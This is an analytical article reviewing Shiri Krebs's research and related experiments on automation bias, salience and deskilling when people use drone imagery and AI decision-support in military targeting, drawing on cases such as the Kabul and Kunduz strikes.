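# Shiri Krebs's research on automation bias and human judgment in military targeting

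## What Krebs studies and what kinds of evidence she uses

Shiri Krebs is a professor of law at Deakin University in Melbourne. She studies how people in armed forces interpret what machines show them, and how those interpretations affect the way they apply the law of armed conflict. This law, also called international humanitarian law, limits how war is fought. Her main argument about targeting is that images from drones and other aircraft leave out a great deal, and that the people who rely on them often do not notice what is missing. The same concern arises for artificial intelligence (AI) that recommends targets, but her published evidence on targeting comes almost entirely from drone and aircraft imagery, so applying it to AI requires caution.

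She has degrees in law and international relations from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and a doctorate from Stanford Law School. Her Deakin University profile lists experiments, surveys, content analysis and interviews among her methods. She has also shared her findings with military and counter-terrorism officials. According to Deakin's record of her activities, she trained senior officers at a US Department of Defense legal institute and taught at the Australian military's law training centre between 2022 and 2024, briefed the United Nations' counter-terrorism directorate in 2023, and gave a keynote address at the German armed forces' leadership academy in 2024.

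### One strike decision

Suppose a commander has to decide whether to strike a truck parked beside a warehouse. The law of armed conflict requires the commander to take precautions in attack, which means doing what is feasible to verify that the truck is a military target and to avoid or reduce harm to nearby civilians.

Krebs writes about aerial visuals, meaning still images, infrared images and live video from drones and other aircraft. When a commander receives drone video, someone still has to judge what it shows, such as whether long objects on a truck are rockets or pipes.

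An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers information or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes such tools as processing large volumes of data for decision-makers at every level of command. In the truck case, the software might combine the video with phone intercepts and a month of vehicle movements, and return "probable weapons transport, 85 per cent". The commander then approves or refuses the strike.

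Once someone has activated it, an autonomous weapon would select and attack the truck with no further human decision. A Pentagon directive reissued in January 2023 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. With decision support, a person always signs off on the attack, but meaningful human control also requires that person to have enough information, time and authority to judge the attack and stop it.

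Even with all of those, the commander can fail in several ways. Automation bias is the tendency to trust machine-generated output more than its reliability warrants, as when the commander accepts the 85 per cent unchecked although the software is right much less often than that. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting or discounting an algorithm's advice more than its reliability warrants. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes an abstract reporting strong evidence of it in a military setting. Salience is the power of one piece of information to draw attention away from others. A commander watching live video of the truck, for example, may miss a radio message about families sheltering in the warehouse. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence so that it fits what one already believes. If an informant predicted a rocket delivery that morning,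 the commander is more likely to mistake the pipes for rockets. Deskilling is the loss of ability that can follow years of using the system, so that if it fails, the commander may no longer be able to judge the scene unaided.

### From legal labels to predictive technologies

Before studying drones, Krebs asked why official investigations of wartime killings so often fail to persuade anyone, and she tested one answer by experiment. In *The Legalization of Truth in International Fact-Finding* (2016), she argued that putting facts in legal terms triggers biases in readers. The fullest published test is her *Law Wars* (2020).

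For that study, a survey company recruited 1,983 Jewish-Israelis in January 2017, a sample built to resemble the adult Jewish-Israeli population. Each participant read what looked like the summary of an official investigation. In the story, a Hamas member kills an Israeli soldier with a bomb in the West Bank, three soldiers chase him into a market and shoot him dead, and their fire also kills unarmed bystanders. Krebs randomly varied three things, which produced sixteen groups: the legal conclusion (four versions), the institution behind the report (the UN Secretary-General or the Israeli Ministry of Defense) and the number of bystanders killed (four or fourteen). Everyone read the same account of the facts, apart from the logo, the institution's name and the death toll.

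Belief in those facts fell as the legal conclusion became harsher:

| Conclusion of the report | Mean belief in the facts (0–100) | Share who believed the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Israel did not violate international law | 58.8 | 65% |
| No conclusion possible | 47.2 | 49% |
| Israel violated international law | 42.3 | 44% |
| Israel committed war crimes | 37.2 | 36% |

The "war crimes" version also raised anger at the report by 22 points compared with the version that had no conclusion. Guilt and empathy stayed low whatever the conclusion. The death toll had no detectable effect on belief in the report, but respondents rated it 10 to 12 points more believable, depending on the analysis, when it was attributed to the ministry rather than the UN.

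These results are solid within their scope. Respondents were randomly assigned, so the gaps come from the labels rather than from prior differences between the groups, and 73% of respondents thought they were reading a real report. The effects are modest. The gap between "war crimes" and "no conclusion" is about a third of a standard deviation, and the gap between "war crimes" and "violation" is about half that. Krebs limits the findings to one society and to a small-scale incident. A more basic limit for research on targeting is that members of the public judged a written report after the event. No soldiers took part, and nobody saw drone images or received advice from a machine. Krebs's later work draws on the idea in *Law Wars* that people's belief in a set of facts can depend on how the facts are presented.

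Krebs turned to predictive technologies in a book chapter, *Predictive Technologies and Opaque Epistemology in Counterterrorism Decision-Making* (2021), which identifies three problems. People assume the output of these technologies is objective and overlook the guesswork that went into producing it. Decisions about suspected terrorists move away from something like proof in court and towards administrative processing, where uncertainty is accepted as normal. And when a decision turns out wrong, people blame the technology, so nobody is held accountable for the human part of the error. Krebs supports this with existing scholarship and observations from military operations. She addresses some of her recommendations to the UN Security Council, whose sanctions system, she argues, helped legitimize weak standards of proof.

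A short companion piece, *Predictive Technologies in Preventive Counterterrorism* (2021), illustrates what such observations can and can't establish. One of its three cases is an Australian air strike on a house in West Mosul in May 2017, which killed two civilians and injured two children. The crew had video from a drone as well as from their own aircraft. The Australian Defence Force acknowledged the casualties, found no faulty action and released nothing on what caused the error. The case supports Krebs's complaint about accountability, but not any claim about what the crew were thinking.

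By then she had drafted her main study of targeting. In 2021, a paper of hers won the American Society of International Law's David D. Caron Prize. The podcast Law and the Future of War gives its title as "The Effects of Visual Evidence on the Application of International Humanitarian Law". The paper appears to be an early version of the article she published two years later, which notes the same prize. Between the two, her Lieber Institute post *Through the Drone Looking Glass* extended the argument from what commanders see to how certain they feel. *Drone-Cinema, Data Practices, and the Narrative of IHL*, from the same period, was more critical and examined how military data practices reinforce a Western-centred account of the law.

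### "Above the Law": four strikes and a framework

*Above the law* (Krebs, 2023) examines four attacks that killed civilians: the Israeli shelling of the Al-Samouni family's house in Gaza in 2009, the Israeli strike on boys at a Gaza beach in 2014, the US attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz in 2015, and the US drone strike on a car in Kabul in 2021. Krebs searched military reports and press coverage of military errors from 2002 to 2022. She kept cases where aerial visuals had contributed to the mistake and the military had released enough of its investigation to reconstruct the decision. She then chose the two most recent cases for each of the two countries with rich material.

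Krebs's evidence is uneven across the cases. Israel has not released its investigation of the beach strike, so she relied mainly on the state's written response to a Supreme Court petition, which was written to defend closing the case. For the Al-Samouni house she had an Israeli government update from 2010, a UN fact-finding report and newspaper accounts. US Central Command released 66 partly redacted pages on Kabul in January 2023, after *The New York Times* sued for them. For Kunduz she had a long Central Command report, heavily redacted in the part on equipment failures, and the summary of a NATO investigation.

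Krebs calls the evidence from these cases anecdotal and writes that any general claim would need further research. She and the investigators knew how each decision had ended, which makes warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. She studied only errors, so her sample leaves out every crew that watched similar footage and judged it correctly. She also chose the four cases because aerial visuals had played a part in the mistake, so they can't be used to estimate how often visuals mislead. They can show how decisions go wrong when visuals do mislead. Krebs argues that the benefits of aerial visuals hide their blind spots, but she doesn't argue that commanders would decide better without them.

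She sorts the problems into three kinds.

- Technical problems belong to the equipment and would exist whoever was using it. The infrared sensors over Kunduz could not show colour, so the aircrew could not see the flag that marked the building as a hospital.
- Cognitive problems belong to people and would arise with any source of information. In Kabul, analysts had a warning about a white Toyota Corolla, and they read eight hours of one driver's errands as preparations for an attack.
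- Human-technical problems come from the combination, or get worse because of it. At the Al-Samouni house, commanders also had communications from troops on the ground, including word of the order that sent local people to the house. Krebs thinks a grainy drone image crowded that information out.

She places salience, automation bias, deskilling and objectification in the last group. Objectification is her term for the way a view from above strips people of individual detail until they fit a category such as "insurgent". The groups overlap. Salience is an ordinary cognitive bias that she includes here only because video makes it stronger, and she says the three kinds usually combine in real decisions. The scheme works well as a checklist for investigators, but it is less useful for deciding which factor caused a given death, since a blurred image, an expectation and a habit of trusting the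 screen would all make the same mistake more likely.

### The drone-vision experiments

Separating those causes requires an experiment, and Krebs has designed one. Deakin University's list of her grants includes a $36,650 contract with the University of Hamburg, from October 2024 to April 2025, to study how drone vision affects targeting and legal decisions. The contract has the same title as a lecture she gave a few days after it ended, so the two probably describe one project. A larger fellowship from the Australian Research Council, worth $446,593, funded her work on predictive technologies in counter-terrorism from 2023 to 2026.

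The lecture notice, Leiden University's *Through the Drone Looking Glass* (2025), outlines a series of experiments in Germany, Australia and the United States that use hypothetical military scenarios. The experiments vary the salience of drone images against non-visual data, the level of certainty an algorithm reports, whether a human or an algorithm reached the conclusion, and whether a task goes to a person or to an autonomous system. They are much closer to AI decision support than anything she had published before. If participants trusted the same conclusion more when it came from an algorithm, even an unreliable one, that would be direct evidence of automation bias. The notice gives no sample size and does not specify whether the participants are soldiers or civilians, which matters a good deal for how widely the results would apply.

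No results seem to have reached print by early December 2026. For now, then, her claims about targeting rest on case analysis and on other people's research, in different proportions:

- Confirmation bias has the firmest footing in one case, because the US military's own investigation of the Kabul strike named it. Krebs also suggests it for the Gaza beach and Kunduz strikes, on her own reading of the documents. For the Al-Samouni house she proposes other biases, such as the ease with which soldiers could recall recent attacks with rocket-propelled grenades.
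- The claim that drone images drew attention away from other evidence is also her reading, backed by two studies by other researchers: a simulation of an emergency, and a field trial in which soldiers on patrol received video from a ground vehicle ahead of them.
- Deskilling rests on an inference from Kunduz. The investigators there blamed human error and failed equipment, and did not test whether the crew had lost any skill.
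- Objectification comes from critical theory, which she applies to all four cases.
- Automation bias is the surprise. Krebs defines it and cites experiments on it, and she argues that it may lead commanders to underestimate doubt when they apply the law, but she does not diagnose it by name in any of the four strikes.

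## How over-trust and deskilling arise

In a real strike, salience, automation bias and deskilling are easy to mistake for confirmation bias, which can occur without a machine. For example, a lookout with binoculars who has heard a rumour about a white car can misjudge an innocent driver as badly as an analyst watching a drone feed.

### Kabul: a warning about a white Toyota

In late August 2021, days after a deadly attack at Kabul airport, US forces had intelligence that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, planned to strike the airport again using a white Toyota Corolla and a motorcycle. On 29 August, drones spotted a white Corolla heading for a building that analysts believed belonged to ISIS-K, and followed the car for about eight hours.

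The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an electrical engineer who worked for an aid organisation. Krebs uses the military's file to show how analysts interpreted his activities that day to fit the warning. They called his driving evasive and thought his erratic route typical of an ISIS-K cell avoiding cameras. They took his careful loading of the car as a sign of explosives, though the containers held water. A motorcycle nearby also matched the warning. When he parked in a courtyard and someone shut the gate, they concluded that he had reached the attack's starting point. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

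Each of these observations also fits a man running errands. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that the Corolla is the most common vehicle in Afghanistan and often appears in threat reports. A clue helps identify an attacker only if it is more common among attackers than among other drivers, and a white Corolla barely meets that test. The analysts seem to have accumulated weak clues until they felt they had proof.

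Lieutenant General Sami Said, who presented the military's findings, told reporters that he had no reason to doubt the intelligence itself. According to Janes, he attributed the error to linking that intelligence to a particular house and car. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that he also thought the earlier airport attack had put the operators on high alert and contributed to their confirmation bias. The official summary, *Fact Sheet Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in AFG* (2021), also lists execution errors and communication breakdowns, so confirmation bias was one of several causes even in the best-documented case.

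Krebs thinks expectation alone doesn't explain what happened, and that the drones made things worse. After commanders had approved the strike, new intelligence from a source other than video indicated that the target would postpone his attack until the next day, so the strike was no longer urgent. The team fired anyway, and Krebs attributes this partly to the influence of the live video.

### Salience: what the picture pushes aside

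In Krebs's account, a camera covers only one area for a limited time, but a moving image that viewers can zoom holds their attention better than a line of text or a radio message. Decision-makers therefore give text and radio messages less weight and tend to forget whatever lies outside the frame. The vivid picture then makes them more confident than the information as a whole justifies. This salience effect differs from confirmation bias because it doesn't require a prior belief.

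The closest experimental support comes from emergency management. In *Seeing is believing?*, McGuirl, Sarter and Woods (2008) gave eight incident commanders live video, like a drone's, of a simulated fire at a petrochemical plant. Nearly all of the commanders missed important changes that other sources reported but the video did not show. They also searched less for information and came up with fewer possible explanations. The later journal article, *Effects of Real-time Imaging on Decision-Making in a Simulated Incident Command Task*, also describes limited cross-checking between sources.

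The study's main strength is that experienced commanders were doing something close to their real job. But there were only eight of them, and all eight had the video, so the study can't show how many would have missed the same changes without it. The researchers' explanation is that the commanders trusted the images too much. Krebs cites the study for both salience and automation bias, but it can't separate the two, because someone who never looks away from the screen and someone who looks away but thinks the screen is enough will both fail to check the other reports.

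In *Close Target Reconnaissance* (2017), Tal Oron-Gilad and Yisrael Parmet had 22 men each walk two kilometres through a military training site built to resemble a town, where they met civilians, suspects and improvised bombs. All the men carried a small display with a route map, and one group also received images from an unmanned vehicle driving 20 to 50 metres ahead. That group was slower than the comparison group to get its bearings and respond to threats, and it reported a heavier workload and more trouble attending to its surroundings.

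Oron-Gilad and Parmet attributed this partly to the novelty of the equipment and partly to how they had set it up. In another study by the same researchers, a display combining aerial and ground video improved identification and orientation scores, according to Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *BGU Researchers Help U.S. Army Improve Intelligence Gathering*. The patrol experiment is good evidence that an extra screen can divert attention, but it provides little evidence about over-trust, since slow reactions don't show that participants believed the screen.

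In the Kabul strike, the late report is weaker evidence of salience than it first appears, because people in the strike cell knew about it and did not want to lose sight of the car. They may have taken a bad gamble deliberately rather than had a lapse of attention. The report also did not correct their main mistake, which was believing that Ahmadi was the bomber. Anyone convinced of that could accept that the attack had been postponed and still want to fire.

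The child on the drone video is even harder to explain by salience. Stars and Stripes reported that the investigation found the child was visible in the compound two minutes before launch, on the video that supposedly dominated everyone's attention. Perhaps they were watching only the car, but trees and an overhanging roof also blocked part of the view, and one analyst who finally noticed movement from the house said there was no time left to react.

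### Firewood at the Al-Samouni house

Krebs has a stronger argument about missing context in the Israeli shelling of the Al-Samouni house in Gaza. On 4 January 2009, Israeli soldiers ordered members of the extended Al-Samouni family out of their homes and into the house of one relative, Wa'el. About 100 people gathered there, most of them women and children. Early the next morning, five men stepped outside to collect firewood for baking bread. A projectile killed two of them near the door. Within five minutes, two or three more projectiles hit the house, killing 19 more people and injuring 19.

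The Israeli military later explained that commanders had mistaken the long pieces of wood in a grainy drone image for rocket-propelled grenades, but it did not ask why. Krebs suggests that recent attacks with such grenades came easily to mind (availability bias) and that men carrying long objects resembled scenes from training (representativeness bias). Both biases are closely related to confirmation bias, and both would also affect a soldier who saw the men directly rather than through a drone.

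Krebs's evidence for salience is the messages from ground troops about the order to gather at the house. To someone who had those messages in mind, a group of men at the door with firewood would have looked much less sinister. But the investigation does not establish whether the commanders considered the messages when they ordered the attack. If the commanders had the messages and ignored them, her explanation is plausible. If the messages never reached the people looking at the image, the failure was one of communication, and a less vivid image would not have helped.

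### Deferring to a machine

Automation bias works through trust. In Krebs's account, people come to regard technology as neutral, so they accept its output without the scrutiny they would give a human source. They stop looking for contrary evidence and become more confident. Drawing on the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, she adds that a machine can also mislead when it gives no warning. If a system normally flags protected sites, a commander may treat the absence of a flag as clearance.

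This comes from an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students completed simulated flights in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick while monitoring gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

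*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, describes 100 events per student. On six, the aid gave no alert when it should have, so the student could make an error of omission. On six others, it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and a student who followed it made an error of commission.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
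|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid gave no alert (of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.92 | No instructions given |
| Correct responses overall (of 100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, against 3% for students without it, and followed about 65% of its wrong instructions. They still did better overall because the aid was usually right. Discussions of automation bias often omit this last result, which shows that an aid can improve the average decision while producing errors that people without it would hardly ever make. In targeting, whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on which errors the aid produces.

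The aid was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, but students who used it put both figures at about 82%. They deferred to it even though they underrated it. Students who felt that it let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Skitka's explanations in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) include mental shortcuts and the tendency to slack off when someone or something else shares the job. If she is right, over-reliance doesn't always come from overestimating the machine's accuracy.

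Students differ from bomber crews, but professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today reported that nearly all the pilots in a set of simulated flights shut down an engine after a false fire alert. Afterwards, they said that such an alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

In another experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs made as many errors as people working alone. Telling participants that they had to verify every instruction made no detectable difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on missed events.

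Automation bias, unlike confirmation bias, does not require a prior belief. The students had no theory about the gauges and followed whatever the aid recommended. The two biases can reinforce each other, since an algorithm's label may create an expectation that shapes how people interpret everything else.

### Do the strikes show automation bias?

Skitka's students received instructions from software. In Kabul, as far as the released record shows, no software identified the Corolla as carrying a bomb. Human analysts drew that conclusion from human intelligence reporting and a video feed, and the feed contained no recommendation. Krebs applies the research to such cases by treating aerial visuals as technology-generated data that people can over-trust. This is reasonable, but it stretches a finding about machine advice to cover pictures that people must interpret themselves.

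On that broad reading, the Al-Samouni house is probably the best candidate of the three. Commanders ordered an attack based on an image too poor to distinguish firewood from grenades, relying on it for more than it could show. But they may have done so because they feared an imminent attack, and might have acted just as fast on a vague report from a human lookout. Nothing in the public record settles that, and Krebs doesn't name automation bias in that case.

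*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* offers a more precise test by separating a weak form, in which people fail to check the machine's output against accessible evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. To find the strong form in a strike, an investigator would need a clear output from a machine, proof that the decision-maker knew of evidence contradicting it, and signs that the machine's authority was decisive. In the Kabul case, the first and third are missing, and the late report meets the second only in part, because it contradicted the urgency but not the identification.

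The Kunduz strike looks almost like the reverse case. On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship set out to support ground forces by firing on a large building. After the crew flew a wide orbit to avoid a suspected threat, their targeting system became less accurate, and the coordinates led their sensor to an empty field. The crew searched by eye and found a large compound about 300 metres to the south, which was the Doctors Without Borders hospital. The navigator questioned the mismatch, the sensor operator returned to the original coordinates, and this time the sensor showed the correct building.

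The crew then asked for a better description of the target and were told it had an outer wall, several buildings and an arch-shaped gate. They found a gate with a covered overhang at the hospital, discussed whether it counted as arched, and decided that it did. The attack killed 42 people. The machine had identified the right place, but the crew preferred a verbal description that seemed to fit the wrong one. Their distrust was understandable, since the same coordinates had just sent them to a field. Krebs's suggestion of confirmation bias fits this sequence well, because the crew were looking for an arch and accepted a gate that roughly matched.

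The crew took off without a fully loaded database of protected sites, so the aircraft's system could not warn them that the hospital was on the list. This resembles an error of omission. If the crew took the lack of a warning as reassurance, that would be automation bias of the kind Deeks describes. Krebs mentions the database failure but does not draw this conclusion, and she cites no testimony that the crew reasoned this way.

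### Lost skill or lost information at Kunduz

Krebs concludes from Kunduz that heavy reliance on technology may lead to deskilling. People who rely on technology to detect threats get less practice in detecting them unaided. Nobody notices the decline while the equipment works, but when a sensor fails, the crew has to rely on judgement weakened by disuse. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, links deskilling to automation bias: each decision to leave a task to the machine may be sensible, but enough of them erode the skill. Confirmation bias, by contrast, can ruin a single decision by someone whose skills are intact.

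But the crew also lacked a great deal of information. They had left in a hurry without the normal briefing. Their electronic systems could not transmit video or receive messages, and the hospital's flag did not show up on infrared. Investigators counted twelve technical failures. Even a crew with perfect judgement might have hit the wrong building under those conditions.

Some of the crew's actions suggest that they could still think without their instruments, which counts against deskilling. The navigator noticed that the field and the compound could not both be the target. The sensor operator found the correct building and voiced concern that nobody at the first compound was acting hostile. The crew failed to turn these doubts into a decision, but poor teamwork or time pressure could explain that as easily as years of dependence on instruments.

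To separate the explanations, researchers could reproduce the Kunduz failures in a simulator and test experienced crews, only some of whom had practised regularly with broken sensors. If the practised crews chose the right building more often with the same limited information, skill would be the likely reason. If both groups failed until someone gave them the list of protected sites, the likely cause would be missing information. Training records showing that the actual crew had become worse at identifying targets unaided over the years would also help, but the case material Krebs presents includes no such records.

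In *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022) compared two groups solving the same puzzles. One group had predictions from a machine-learning system for the first half, and then the researchers withdrew the system without warning. The other group never had it. Both groups had the same information in the second half, so a missing tool could not explain any difference between them. The group that had lost the system did worse, and the size of the drop depended on how blindly people had trusted the predictions. But because the task was new to everyone, these participants had failed to learn a skill rather than lost one they already had, as happens in deskilling.

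### Newer evidence from users of AI advice

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) gave some participants AI help with reading-comprehension problems and then took it away. Among 168 people, those who had been helped solved an average of 76% of the final three problems, compared with 89% for the others. They also skipped more of these problems, which suggests that part of the drop came from less willingness to keep trying. That matters in an office or a classroom, but it seems less likely to explain a drop in performance by a gunship crew in combat, a limitation shared by most of the 2026 experiments.

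In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants could ask a simulated assistant for help with logic puzzles. They asked more often when asking had little downside, and those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone. Weaker solvers may have asked more, so this comparison is less convincing than one between randomly assigned groups. *Brainrot* (2026) summarises a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice programmers. Those with AI help understood the code less well and were worse at debugging, especially if they had used the help passively.

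Evidence about people who already had the skill is much scarcer, and the best-known example comes from medicine. A 2025 study in several centres compared experienced doctors' colonoscopies before and after their clinics introduced AI. When working without the AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterward. This is much closer to what Krebs has in mind, because these doctors had learned to do the job unaided.

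*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains why other researchers dispute that reading. The study covered only nineteen doctors. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they were likely to have, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking for them. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. An earlier randomised trial had found that the same class of AI did not improve detection, so it isn't clear that the doctors had enough help from it to become dependent.

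## What experiments with soldiers show about AI recommendations

Researchers other than Krebs ran the experiments that gave soldiers AI recommendations. They tested whether people who decide on the use of force accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, a concern Krebs shares. They found less automation bias than many legal scholars expected, and reported the opposite error in the largest experiment. How reassuring these results are depends on how each team counted mistakes.

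### Counting the two errors

In the usual test, a participant makes a judgement without help, receives advice, and then makes a final judgement. The researchers know the right answer and deliberately make some of the advice wrong.

Suppose a soldier sorts 200 photographs of trucks into military and civilian, and a program then gives its own answer for each. On 140 trucks the two agree, so the soldier has no reason to change anything and those cases reveal little about trust. On the other 60 they disagree:

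| Program's advice | Soldier switches | Soldier keeps first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (20 trucks) | 8 (automation bias) | 12 (correct rejection) |
| Right (40 trucks) | 30 (correct use) | 10 (algorithm aversion) |

The soldier followed wrong advice in 8 of 20 cases (40%) and rejected right advice in 10 of 40 (25%). If the researchers had divided by all 200 trucks, the rates for the same behaviour would have been 4% and 5%, so a low percentage may only reflect a large denominator.

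If the program had never been wrong, the first row would be empty, and a soldier who accepted every recommendation would seem to be using it perfectly. An experiment therefore has to include wrong advice to measure harmful over-trust.

The soldier must also be able to check the advice, because when a photograph is too blurred to read, it is sensible to follow a program that is usually right, even if it turns out to be wrong. Some researchers also tell part of the sample that the same advice came from a human analyst, to separate trust in machines from a general willingness to take advice.

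### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

For *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI decision-support system used in targeting. They then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, comparing their willingness to approve strikes when the information came from the system and when it came from human intelligence officers.

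Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike on information from human officers than from a machine, especially when they expected a lot of collateral damage. The abstract that Schneier quotes calls this strong evidence of algorithm aversion. The researchers also tested "explainable AI" features, which show the user what a recommendation is based on. According to a reader's account on Schneier's blog, they added three pieces of source data to each strike scenario in the second experiment. With the extra detail, the gap between the human and machine sources disappeared.

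Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions a wrong recommendation, or a correct answer against which the researchers could mark a decision. Both describe differences in how participants responded to the two sources. The project plan, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, sets out the same comparison, intended to test whether decision-makers will defer more to AI than to human analysts. On that evidence, Shereshevsky's statement that the team found no automation bias means that participants did not favour the machine over a human. The published accounts do not show whether participants would have caught the machine's mistakes.

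Participants could trust AI less than human officers and still approve far too many strikes on its advice. This would happen if the evidence justified only half of the proposed strikes, but participants approved 80% of those backed by human officers and 70% of those backed by AI.

Describing the gap as aversion also assumes that the AI's information was as reliable as the officers'. If participants had good reason to think it was less reliable, their caution was justified. They were most cautious when the expected collateral damage was greatest, which is when the law of armed conflict requires the most care.

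The effect of explanations is ambiguous for the same reason. Closing the gap is an improvement if the recommendations are sound, but if they are poor, the explanations have made people more willing to approve bad strikes. According to the abstract, participants evaluated the recommendations more thoughtfully, which is encouraging, but we would need to know whether the explanations helped them reject the wrong ones.

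Still, the experiment is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's. The sample was large, the participants were military personnel, and the software closely resembled a real tool. Shereshevsky asks readers to treat the results with caution because they come from a single study.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) did include wrong advice. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets training to become army officers at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in an earlier experiment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had run that experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

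Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. To measure the two errors, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

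| Response to AI advice in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is the better measure of automation bias, because the first row's denominator includes rounds in which the advice was right. The second row's estimates adjust for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task, and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public). On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

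The third row is much less convincing. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, with an AI adviser in about 44% of them. That makes roughly 519 rounds, almost exactly the 516 in the table, so the total seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. About half of the 516, some 258, would have had right advice, and the researchers count 229 of those as aversion. It is hard to believe that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. Most had probably already identified the aircraft correctly and had nothing to change. The researchers themselves caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the algorithm.

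Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have helped the cadets do better than the public, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, but once the researchers accounted for which group a person belonged to, neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The groups also differed in other ways. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more common. The cadets all attended one American institution, and 72% were men, compared with 43% of the public sample.

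The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who can see that the tail is the wrong shape has less reason to defer to an algorithm. The statistical adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

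An Australian experiment came closer to a decision to fire. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested 81 trainee officers in 2024. Each played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect a reconnaissance team, watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds, and decided whether to shoot the person in each clip. That person held a rifle or a camera in one series of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. Some clips carried labels like those from object-recognition software, and the researchers made half of these labels wrong.

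The researchers compared trainees' decisions across clips with correct labels, wrong labels and no labels. Because the trainees didn't record a first judgement before seeing a label, the study can't show who changed their mind, but the task is closer to how a soldier would use such a tool.

The labels had no statistically significant effect. With the clear footage, trainees made the right decision 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with none and 75.9% with wrong ones. The researchers suspected that nobody had needed help because the footage was so clear, so they darkened and blurred it for a second round with 27 new participants. The labels still had no significant effect, although more trainees now said the labels had influenced them.

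With so few people, the second round could easily have missed a real effect. For a man in military clothing with a rifle, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 70% without a label and 87% with a wrong one, and even this difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant.

The object the person was holding mattered far more. In the clear footage, replacing the rifle with an unusually shaped camera cut the estimated chance of a correct decision from 94% to 32%. By that estimate, about two-thirds of trainees would have shot someone holding a camera, which is evidence against the researchers' description of their participants as hesitant to fire. An accurate label could have prevented some of those mistakes if the trainees had trusted it.

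Participants had little reason to follow the labels. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that they had warned participants that labels could be wrong. Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. When there are only two possible answers, a label that is wrong half the time carries no information, so ignoring it is correct. Ignoring the labels would be algorithm aversion only if they deserved more trust than participants gave them.

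The advice at West Point was also wrong about half the time, which may explain much of the contrast with older research. The aid in Skitka's flight simulation was nearly always right, and students followed most of its wrong instructions. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. Armed forces would want a system that is right most of the time, so the newer experiments may underestimate how often soldiers would follow its mistakes.

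### How the results bear on Krebs's argument

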